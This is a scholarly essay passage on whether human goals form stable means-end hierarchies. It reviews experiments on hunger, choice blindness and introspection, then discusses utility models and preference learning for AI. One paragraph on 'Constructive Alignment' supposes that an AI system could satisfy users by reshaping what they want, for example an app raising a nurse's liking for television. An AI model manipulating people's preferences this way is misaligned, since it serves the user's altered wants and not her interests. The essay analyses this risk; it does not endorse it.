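Outside the laboratory, we can tell that a goal is dormant by looking at what someone does to protect it when nothing around her reminds her of it. The nurse, for example, has set up a monthly payment for her daughter's school fees, and she would be upset if a colleague told her the school was closing. If she goes to an auction and finds herself badly wanting to beat another bidder, that wish exists only in the auction room, since she hadn't hoped to beat anyone when she set out and wouldn't pay anything to do so the next morning.

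A defender of stability could say that she has a standing goal of beating anyone who bids against her. If so, she should sometimes look for auctions or regret missing one. If she does neither, the standing goal is just a new description of what she did at the auction.

### Choosing next week's snack

Hunger affects choices more reliably than priming does, and it raises the same question about stability. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked people to choose a snack, either fruit or junk food, to receive a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether people were hungry when they chose. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin later tabulated the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

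| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Not hungry when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The difference between the columns is consistent with stable ends, since someone whose ends are fixed can still expect to want chocolate more on an empty stomach. The difference between the rows is stranger, because hunger today doesn't affect how a snack will taste next Tuesday. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to an "empathy gap" between a person's present and future selves. On their account, hungry people find it hard to imagine being full, so they expect to want the chocolate more than they will. If that is right, hunger distorted people's beliefs but didn't change their ends. Asking people to predict how much they would enjoy each snack would help test this explanation, because if it is correct, the predictions should account for the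 choices.

When the snacks arrived, participants could choose again, and they took the unhealthy ones far more often than they had in advance. Miller's theory predicts this kind of reversal for a patient at the dentist's door. The snacks were the same, and people who received theirs after lunch had known a week earlier that they would have eaten. They presumably cared about both health and pleasure on both days, so their ends may have been stable, but they gave pleasure more weight relative to health when the chocolate was in front of them. A defender of the hierarchy could say that they had underestimated the temptation, but this doesn't explain which choice reflects what they really wanted.

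Hunger can also affect choices that don't involve food. Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment that compared people who had fasted for ten hours with people who had eaten within the last two. Both groups answered questions such as whether they would rather have five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. Hunger made people less willing to wait for food, and its effect on their willingness to wait for other rewards was about a quarter as large. Hunger gives a person a good reason to want chocolate soon, but no similar reason to hurry for something that won't feed her. The effect on other rewards is modest, and it may be general impatience rather than a change in what she ultimately wants.

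### One means with several purposes

Situations often activate more than one goal, and people look for ways to serve them together. Woo Young Chun and colleagues (2011) gave people an explicit goal while another goal was active in the background. When the options served the explicit goal equally well, people tended to choose one that also served the background goal. The researchers used subtle cues to activate some of the background goals, so independent teams should also repeat these experiments.

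Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski (2007) found that the more goals people thought an activity served, the less effective they thought it was for each one. In one experiment, participants tried a pen that was also a laser pointer. Those who had used the pointer were later less likely to choose that pen when they needed to write something. The researchers call this dilution, and their explanation is that when a means is associated with many goals in a person's memory, its association with each is weaker.

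People can favour means that serve several purposes even while thinking them less effective for each one. Suppose one course would serve only the nurse's promotion, which gives it a strength of 4. Another would serve her promotion equally well and also her interest in intensive care, which is worth a further 3. If the second purpose makes her think the course is a fifth less effective for each, its strength falls from 7 to 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6. She will still prefer it when both goals are on her mind. But if she is thinking only about promotion, she will compare 3.2 with 4 and choose the first course.

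Dilution is consistent with derivation, because the nurse's motivation still depends on how useful she thinks the course is. Her mistake is in estimating its usefulness. People are sometimes right to expect less of a means that serves several goals, since a penknife with twelve tools often cuts worse than a kitchen knife. But the laser didn't make the pen write any worse, and the nurse's interest in the second course doesn't make it any less likely to get her promoted.

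When an action serves several goals, it is harder to say what the action is for, because the best answer depends on which alternative it is compared with. If a colleague asks the nurse why she is taking a course instead of staying at home, the best answer may be "for the promotion". If he asks why she chose this course over another that was just as good for her career, the best answer is that it interests her.

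Removing one goal at a time doesn't always reveal a single purpose either. If we ignore dilution, promotion contributes 4 and interest 3. If it takes a strength of 2 to get her to class, she would go for either reason alone. An observer who removed promotion, restored it, and then removed interest would see no change, and might conclude that she goes for neither. If it takes a strength of 5, she needs both, and removing either keeps her at home. The observer might then credit her attendance entirely to promotion and also entirely to interest. This rules out the assumption that every action has one purpose and that "why?" always has one correct answer, but it doesn't count against the hierarchy claim.

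### Desires that get in the way

Goals that can't share a means often compete. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012) studied this by giving 205 adults in Germany a device that signalled several times a day for a week. At each signal, people reported whether they had felt a desire in the last half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with another goal, and whether they had tried to resist it or acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often for things like food, sleep and drink.

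Slightly more than half of these desires involved no conflict. People tried to resist about two fifths of all the desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they tried to resist.

Conflicts like these are compatible with a person ranking all her goals on a common scale. Many are about time or money and would disappear if she had more, so they don't show that her final ends are opposed. The failures to resist temptation are harder to interpret, because when a man eats the cake he is trying not to eat, either his ranking briefly changed or something else moved him.

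Hofmann and colleagues also found that people were more likely to act on a desire if they had been drinking alcohol or if others around them were already doing what they wanted to do. The situation may have changed how people ranked their goals, but the study can't establish this, because people may have decided to enjoy themselves before going where others were drinking. To find out, an experimenter would have to assign people to settings at random and offer them the same choice in each.

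Robert Emmons and Laura King (1988) studied longer-lasting conflicts between goals. They asked students to list 15 things they typically tried to do, and to rate how far success in each would help or harm the others. Students with more conflict among their goals reported more negative moods and physical complaints, and had visited the health centre more often. In a second study, students tended to think a lot about the goals that conflicted with others but act on them less.

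In a 2017 meta-analysis, Joanna Gray, Daniel Ozer and Robert Rosenthal confirmed that people with more goal conflict have somewhat lower well-being and more distress. The correlation with distress was about 0.3, so conflict accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences in distress between people. Conflict may make people unhappy, but unhappy people may also notice more conflict, and a shortage of money could cause both. Nobody's list of 15 goals is complete, either, so a student who wants to please her parents but doesn't write that down will appear to have fewer conflicts than she does.

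### More and less orderly goals

The hierarchy claim might describe some people better than others. *The Structure of Goals* (2011), a thesis from North Dakota State University, measured how far each person's goals formed a hierarchy that separated intrinsic goals from extrinsic ones. When people with more hierarchical goals faced frustrating events, their urge to quit was less likely to grow. In a second study, bad news about their progress harmed only people whose goals weren't hierarchical. One possible reason is that someone who knows what a failed step was for can look for another way to the same end.

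In *Exploring Taught Postgraduate Student Goal Hierarchies*, Smith (2020) asked more than 200 master's students at a British university to list their daily tasks, goals for the next few years, identities and core values, then draw links to show where one item helped or hindered another. Some of the resulting maps were well connected, while others fell into separate parts. Students with better-connected maps reported fewer negative feelings, yet a larger share of their links were conflicts, which is surprising given Emmons and King's results. Smith suggests that it may be good to be able to see one's conflicts. But she tested many correlations without a prior hypothesis, and some would be expected to appear by chance.

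The students differed in how they connected their goals, but the form they filled in already had tasks at the bottom and values at the top. Even a student whose goals had no clear order would have produced a map with four levels. Her links recorded which goals helped each other, not which she wanted for the sake of other goals. To find out whether people differ in how hierarchical their motivation is, researchers could let them draw arrows between goals in any direction, including in circles, and then follow them for a few years. When a student lost interest in a career or found it closed to her, the researchers could see whether she also dropped the goals she had marked as being only for its sake.

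## Experiments on how people explain their own motives

The goal maps that Smith's students drew had four levels because the form had four levels, and an interview can also impose a structure. In laddering, a consumer research method that Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman described in 1988, the interviewer asks why someone prefers a product, then keeps asking why each answer matters to her. If an interviewer did this with the nurse and her course, she would probably give a chain of four or five reasons. She would be unlikely to repeat a goal she had already named, because that would sound like a failure to answer, so her chain would have no loops, whatever her motives were like. How much the chain reveals about her motives depends on how people arrive at such answers.

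### Reasons that sound right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at the mental process that produced it. These explanations are correct when the real cause is obvious.

In one of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. Memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students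 who said "Tide" usually explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People can also mistake an effect for a cause. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said these features had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the features. If people make similar mistakes about their goals, a man might say he works long hours to pay for a large house when he actually bought the house to justify the hours.

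Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them to explain how they got the idea. Maier showed some people a useless hint before the helpful one, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint.

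Outsiders who only read about such experiments gave much the same explanations as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson take this as a sign that both groups relied on common beliefs about what causes what. That is a reasonable suspicion, but matching answers don't prove it. A stranger may correctly guess that a man ate because he was hungry, even though the man himself knows this without guessing.

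### What the early studies leave open

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a participant could have been right to name another cause as more important.

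In the detergent study, if 20 of 100 students who learned the word pairs said "Tide", about 10 of them would have said it anyway. Those 10 would be right to deny that the word pairs made a difference. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made the related criticism that the researchers could see the effect by comparing two groups, but each participant belonged to only one group and could not make that comparison.

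Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers in the stockings study had been asked about the wrong cause. The shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it seemed at least as good as the others. Position would then have affected their choice only by determining which pair they saw last. They could honestly say they had been judging quality, although they were still wrong to think one pair was better.

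These criticisms weaken the claim that people have hardly any access to their reasons. The studies still show that people can confidently give explanations that sound just like correct ones but leave out something important.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons that couldn't be true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

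Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the detection rate to at most 26%. Participants did no better when the two faces were less alike. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but they still noticed at once no more than 27% of switches between dissimilar faces. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out that people had noticed but been afraid to speak up.

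Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of switched and unswitched choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

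Faces are hard to describe and little depended on the choice, but the team also found choice blindness for things people know well. When shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and the researchers secretly swapped the samples, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they noticed no more than half. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a survey about moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it.

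The switched trials prove that people can make up reasons without knowing it, but not that they do so when nobody has tricked them. A participant who believes she chose the photograph she is holding has good evidence that she liked it, and may answer by saying what she finds attractive in it now. Outside the laboratory, a person's belief that she chose what she is holding is nearly always correct.

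### Liking something because one chose it

Choosing can also change what people like. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then choose one of two to keep as a gift. When they rated the appliances again, they tended to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Many psychologists concluded that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose the nurse's true liking for two mugs is 5.5 and 4.5, but her ratings vary a little from day to day and she happens to rate both at 5. She will probably choose the first mug because she likes it more, and that choice reveals a difference her first ratings missed. When she rates the mugs again, her ratings will average 5.5 and 4.5, a gap of one point, even though her liking never changed.

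Researchers can remove this artefact by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice can't have caused any change between their two ratings. If ratings change more in people who choose after the first rating and before the second, choosing probably caused the extra change. In 2021, Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that used this kind of control and found an average effect (d) of 0.40.

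Another solution is to have people make a choice that can't reflect their preferences. In 2010 Tali Sharot and others told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed too briefly to read, when the screen had shown only nonsense. Participants later gave the destination they thought they had chosen a higher rating than before, but not when a computer had chosen for them. Choice blindness has a similar effect. Johansson and others found in 2014 that people who had accepted a switched face as their own choice later rated it higher and were more likely to pick it when they saw the pair again.

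The artefact explains only part of the original finding. The remaining effect counts modestly against stability, because people came to like something more without learning anything new about it. Most of the evidence concerns minor things such as snacks and posters, so it supports only weak conclusions about the ends that organise someone's life.

People may also fail to notice that they have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had a free choice. Their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions. Someone who says she has always wanted to be a surgeon may be making the same mistake, so a person's memory of her past ends is poor evidence that those ends have been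 stable.

### Evidence that people know their reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The researchers described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, and varied the features from choice to choice. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the 100 choices and calculated how closely they matched each person's report.

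| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for outside observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| People who correctly described their whole method of choosing | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the others were nearly as accurate (second row). People were worse at describing their method, such as whether they had given equal weight to all the features they used, though guessing would have been right only about 17% of the time.

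Comparing the participants with the observers directly tests Nisbett and Wilson's account. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and was paid more for a more accurate description of how that person had chosen. The participants got no such bonus, but Morris and colleagues found that the participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the actual weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants evidently knew something they couldn't have learned from their choices and common sense alone.

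They may have known it by introspection, or they may have drawn on private knowledge, such as a memory of hating life in a small flat. Morris and colleagues think private knowledge is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the participant in characteristics such as age and background were also no more accurate than other observers. Whatever the explanation, participants' own reports were more accurate than those of well-informed outsiders.

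The results surprised specialists. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and the senior academics among them had predicted 0.32. However, individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured, including how introspective people said they were, explained who was accurate.

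### Why the tasks give different answers

Morris and colleagues tested people under conditions that favored accurate self-reports. Participants saw the features in a table, weighed them repeatedly, and were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers with the stockings made one choice and had no reason to think about position. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that attention may be the important difference, since people might miss events in their own minds as they miss things in plain sight while looking for something else. It proposes training people to attend to a mental process and checking whether their reports improve. For example, familiarity makes people like things more, but they don't usually mention it as a reason, so successful training should lead them to mention it.

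The experiments also tested different abilities. A woman can know that she cares twice as much about a home's size as about its kitchen without knowing that she prefers whichever home she sees last. She would do well in Morris's task and badly in Nisbett and Wilson's, without contradiction. Johansson's participants instead had to notice that the result of a choice was wrong and remember why they had made the choice.

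None of these studies tested whether people know what they want something *for*. Someone who accurately reports that size matters most to her may want the space for a child, for parties or to impress her sister. Morris's task gives reason to trust what people say about the considerations they compared. It gives much less reason to trust the second, third and fourth answers in a laddering interview, which go beyond what the person had in front of her when she chose.

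### Making up a reason and then using it

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes rationalisation as what happens when people act and then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. They often then adopt those beliefs and desires as their own.

Cushman argues that it is useful for people to treat their actions as if they had reasoned their way to them, because much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms. These can be good guides to action, since learning, evolution and culture have shaped them, but they don't specify what the action is for. Planning requires explicit beliefs and goals, and people can extract a goal from an action by treating it as reasoned. Computer scientists do something similar in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes an agent's behaviour and works out what reward would make that behaviour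 sensible.

Suppose a senior colleague once drilled a nurse to look at a patient's breathing before the monitor, and she now does it automatically. When a student asks why, she says she wants to catch problems the monitor misses, though she had never thought of this before. Her answer is false as an explanation of why she looked at the patient first this morning, but it is probably a good account of why the habit is worth having. By giving that reason, she also makes the habit a means to catching those problems, so the reason is accurate from then on. On a ward with different equipment, she may now look for other signs that the machines don't pick up.

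If Cushman is right, explaining oneself creates part of the hierarchy of means and ends. People would then be more likely to have orderly goals in the areas of life where others ask them for reasons.

The reply *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) objects that rationalisation can damage planning by adding errors to the beliefs a person uses to plan. A smoker who decides that he smokes to stay calm may then smoke more before an interview, even though much of his tension comes from craving the next cigarette. Both effects surely occur, and Cushman's claim depends on which is more common. An experimenter could teach people a useful habit and a harmful one, ask half of them to explain what they were doing, and then change the task. If Cushman is right about the benefit, explaining the useful habit should help people adapt. The harm could be measured by how much longer people kept the harmful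 habit if they had explained it than if they had not.

### Is there a need for competence?

Psychologists also attribute motives to people. They may say that someone explores, practises and solves puzzles because she has a need for competence. Murayama and Jach argue that broad needs like this are not direct causes of behaviour but labels for regularities that other processes produce, much as "the average person" is a label for a pattern in many people.

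Their main example is a model of how people look for information. A person notices a gap in her knowledge and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it. If the expected reward is high enough, she looks for the answer. Finding it feels good, which makes her value similar information more in future. It also adds to her knowledge, which lets her notice further gaps. Suppose the nurse has one question about ventilators, and every article she reads answers one question and raises two more. She will have two open questions after the first article and eleven after the tenth.

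The model contains only gaps, expected rewards and a growing store of knowledge. No part of it represents mastery or competence, although anyone watching her would say that she wanted to master the subject. The need for competence gives a single explanation for why she starts reading and why she continues for years. The model explains the first by the reward for information and the second by the growing number of questions. According to the model, if the articles stopped raising new questions, she would still look things up but lose her lasting interest in ventilators.

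Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, replies that a need can be a cause even if smaller processes make it up. On a common view of causation, A causes B if changing A is a way of changing B. If psychologists can change how much people explore by changing their need for competence, the need is a cause. Scarantino adds that Murayama and Jach's argument would rule out too many other causes. If a need were not a cause because lower-level processes explain it, expected rewards would not be causes either, because brain cells explain them, and brain cells would not be causes because subatomic particles explain them.

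Other critics accused Murayama and Jach of reductionism, or said that psychologists' theories already describe the mental processes behind motivation, using concepts such as expectancy and value. Murayama and Jach answer that those concepts also need explaining, since saying that people pursue what they value doesn't show how they come to value it. They say they don't want to abolish talk of needs, which they call useful fictions for making predictions. They accept Dubourg and colleagues' point that evolution can guide the search for mechanisms, but think it shaped the particular processes rather than a general motive that controls them.

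Murayama and Jach's best answer to Scarantino is that nobody has isolated the need for autonomy as a cause. A training programme that leads teachers to give pupils more choice may change how the pupils behave, but it changes many other things too, so its success doesn't show that it worked through a need for autonomy. Murayama and Jach are right about this, and Scarantino is right that something with parts can still be a cause. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Scarantino also suspects that "need for competence" covers too many different things, such as a student exploring possible degrees and a rat exploring a maze.

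This dispute affects what belongs at the top of the hierarchy. If the model is correct, the nurse may want to understand ventilators for its own sake, with no further goal of being competent. Her chain of goals would still end, but one step earlier than she or a psychologist might say. Murayama and Jach's criticism applies to broad needs. They find it more plausible that specific goals direct behaviour, so their criticism gives no reason to doubt that the nurse wants her daughter to go to a good school.

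### When to trust a reported chain

People are most reliable about their own motives when they have recently compared clear alternatives several times and are asked which features mattered to them. A tenant who has viewed twenty flats, for example, can probably say how much she cared about rent and distance from work. People are less reliable when they made a single choice, when the options were hard to put into words, or when something in the setting may have influenced them without their noticing. Their reasons for choosing a career or a spouse are especially hard to check, because they usually make those choices only once or twice and retell the story for years afterwards.

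Longer chains are also less reliable. If each link in a reported chain has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has about a 41% chance of being entirely right. The last link, which names the terminal goal, is often the one the person had thought about least before the interviewer asked.

A researcher can test a person's stated motive by treating it as a prediction. For example, a nurse might say that she wants a promotion for the income. If the hospital then gave everyone on her grade the rise that the promotion would bring, without promoting them, she should lose most of her interest in being promoted. If she applied just as eagerly, her answer had left something out, or her reasons had changed since she gave it.

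## Consequences for utility models of human values

If a nurse says she wants a promotion for the income, an observer can test her answer. Many economists and computer scientists instead record what she chooses, without asking her why, and look for a utility function that fits her choices. Such a function can exist even if most of the hierarchy claim is false, but in that case it may be a poor guide to what she wants.

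### What a utility function requires

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit a utility function. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four conditions these preferences must meet.

1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
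2. *Transitivity*: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
3. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
4. *Independence*: if she likes B at least as much as A, replacing A with B in a lottery never makes the lottery worse for her.

A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function fits them. Her preferences between lotteries also show how far apart the outcomes are relative to one another. Suppose the nurse ranks a promotion above a day-shift post, and the day-shift post above her present job. If she would be equally happy with the day-shift post or with a 75% chance of promotion and a 25% chance of staying where she is, we can give her present job a utility of 0, promotion 1 and the day-shift post 0.75. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary,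 but on any scale the day-shift post is three quarters of the way from her present job to promotion.

None of these conditions concerns why she wants the promotion, so a colleague who wants it for its own sake could have exactly the same utilities. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory doesn't separate means from ends. It treats both actions and outcomes as things that might be true, and the desirability of each is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. We can divide each of those ways into more specific ones and average again, so the theory needs no terminal goals.

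A utility model needs a common scale, because completeness and transitivity together require one consistent ordering. But a common scale isn't enough, because preferences must also be continuous. Someone who puts food strictly before friendship has a consistent ordering, but her preferences violate continuity, since she wouldn't accept even a tiny risk to her food for any amount of friendship.

People's choices can also violate independence. In a well-known problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the opposite. No utility function for money fits both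 choices. The whole hierarchy claim could still be true of people who make them, since they may want money for one fixed purpose and always prefer more of it. A modeller can restore the fit by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a worse outcome than an ordinary nothing.

### When part of the hierarchy fails

Suppose a modeller gives utility only to the schooling of the nurse's daughter, and values the nurse's income by what it does for the schooling. If the nurse keeps taking extra shifts after her daughter has left school, the model is wrong. The modeller can formally give money some utility of its own, but this is the right repair only if the nurse now wants money for itself. If she just hasn't noticed that she already has enough, the modeller should change the beliefs the model gives her instead. Neither repair suits the kind of addict Keramati and Gutkin describe,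 for whom the drug has different values at different levels of a single decision.

A failure of termination is easy to miss because habits can be consistent. If the nurse attends her class only because it is Tuesday, a model fitted to her attendance will assign the class a high utility. It will correctly predict that she attends next Tuesday, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to choose her a present. A better model treats the habit as a shortcut and assigns utility only to things she wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such explanation, that habits save people from laborious planning when time is short.

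Loops can lead a modeller to count the same value twice. Suppose the nurse values running at 3 and fitness at 4 for their own sake, and each gains half the other's total value by being a means to it. Running is then worth 6.67 and fitness 7.33, which add up to 14. The utility function should include only the 7 that she assigns to them for their own sake. For the woman who wants her choir and her friends together, but neither alone, the modeller can instead give the combination a utility of 10 and each part alone a utility of 0.

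If people's ends vary with their condition, the modeller can include the condition in the outcome, which economists call state-dependent utility. In the encyclopedia's example, someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa should treat "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" as different outcomes. Chocolate when hungry and chocolate when full can likewise have different utilities. This accounts for the effect of expected hunger in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, but not for the effect of being hungry while choosing.

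The modeller could represent that with one utility function for the hungry person and another for the same person after lunch, but would then have to decide which one counts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that try to satisfy people's preferences. It argues that people have layers of preferences with different time horizons, and that it is unclear which layer has authority. It also argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with such systems, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want. Suppose the nurse values an evening class at 7 and an evening of television at 3. If an app gets her to value television at 9 and then supplies it, this is an improvement according to her new utility function.

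The common scale fails if a person can't rank two of her ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would make her prefer it, but it may not. A modeller can give each option a list of scores, one for each thing the person cares about, or a range instead of a single number. The model then leaves some options unranked. Many decision theorists think such gaps are rational, provided the person could fill them without contradicting herself. The gaps need not expose her to a money pump, since she can refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

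### Repairs that fit any choice

These repairs can leave a model unable to predict anything. Suppose someone chooses between ten snacks, two at a time. With one utility per snack, the model has ten numbers for 45 possible choices, so the modeller can predict many choices from a few. Separate utilities for when she is hungry and when she is full make 20 numbers for 90 choices, which still rules out many patterns of choice. But if the modeller instead treats an apple offered against crisps as a different outcome from an apple offered against a bun, the model needs 90 numbers for 45 choices. Those numbers could fit any choices, including circular ones, and would predict nothing about a pair she hadn't yet faced.

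In an even emptier example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility of 1 for buying exactly those things in that order, and 0 for everything else, explains her behaviour perfectly. Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025) likewise argue in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism* that unless preferences are at least somewhat stable over time, an economist can explain any action as what the person preferred at that instant.

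Adding objectives weakens a model more gradually. If the modeller knows only that the nurse will take a job that is better on every objective, the model can predict the choice only between jobs where one is better on all of them. If scores on different objectives are unrelated, this is true of half of all pairs of jobs with two objectives, one pair in 16 with five, and one in 512 with ten.

A repair is informative if the modeller decides beforehand which circumstances matter and can recognise them without looking at the choice. Hunger passes this test because a researcher can record when someone last ate. A person's mood when she chose a cake fails it if her choice is the only evidence of that mood.

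### Two things that always come together

Even a well-behaved utility function can leave open what a person values. Suppose the hospital promotes everyone who completes a training course and nobody else, so the nurse can have both or neither. An observer infers from her other choices that the pair is worth 10 to her, but at least three ways of weighting the course and the promotion fit that total.

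| Weight on training | Weight on promotion | Value of both | Value of training once promotion is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

More choices of the same kind won't help, because every option includes both the course and the promotion or neither. The difference between the rows matters if the hospital abolishes the promotion but keeps the course. If the evenings she would give up are worth 4 to her, the first and third rows predict that she will enrol, and the second predicts that she won't. She might instead value only the combination, and then she would also turn down the course. To distinguish that case from the second row, the hospital would have to offer her a promotion without the course.

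In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) questions the common assumption in AI research that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. The nurse's preference for the pair, for example, doesn't show whether she values learning, rank or both. A system that had learned only that preference couldn't determine which to offer her if she could have only one.

An observer can solve this problem by breaking the link, as Suzie's concert tickets did, as long as the nurse has understood the news. If she still enrols, that suggests she values the course, although she might be making a mistake.

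### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a hidden planner, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. They suppose that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further experiment could reveal anything new.

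The observer still can't work out the nurse's reward function. Perhaps she wants the things she usually pursues and plans fairly well. Perhaps she wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever the reward. Perhaps she is rewarded only for doing exactly what she does at each moment. Or perhaps she hates everything she pursues, and her planner reliably picks what she hates most. All four explanations fit everything she does, and so does any other reward function if we choose the planner to match.

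When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. With a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward, any such program also produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour. The two odd explanations, in which she wants nothing or wants only to do what she does, take just a few instructions more than that description, so they are among the simplest available.

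Simplicity doesn't rule out the opposite of a sensible explanation either. For any planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting. The program is hardly longer and produces the same behaviour, but under this explanation the nurse wants to avoid everything she wanted under the original one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the odd ones. It would have to include the exact strength of each human bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine, and why. Their main conclusion doesn't need the conjecture, because simplicity couldn't pick out the right explanation even if all of them were equally simple. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language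 in which the favoured explanation was a single character.

People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that any method of learning values from behaviour needs some. The experiments on derivation relied on them too. A researcher who makes a rat ill after it eats a food assumes that the rat now wants the food less, not that it likes being ill.

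Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A choice made after long thought is then better evidence of what someone wants than a hasty one. The assumption also makes it less plausible that a nurse is carefully planning to get what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar approach and objected that it seemed extremely difficult in practice and that it assumed human goals were roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection doesn't apply if the assumption limits only how people think and leaves their goals open. The assumption is a good one, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because it adds the kind of information about people that Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing.

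### Guessing a player's goal

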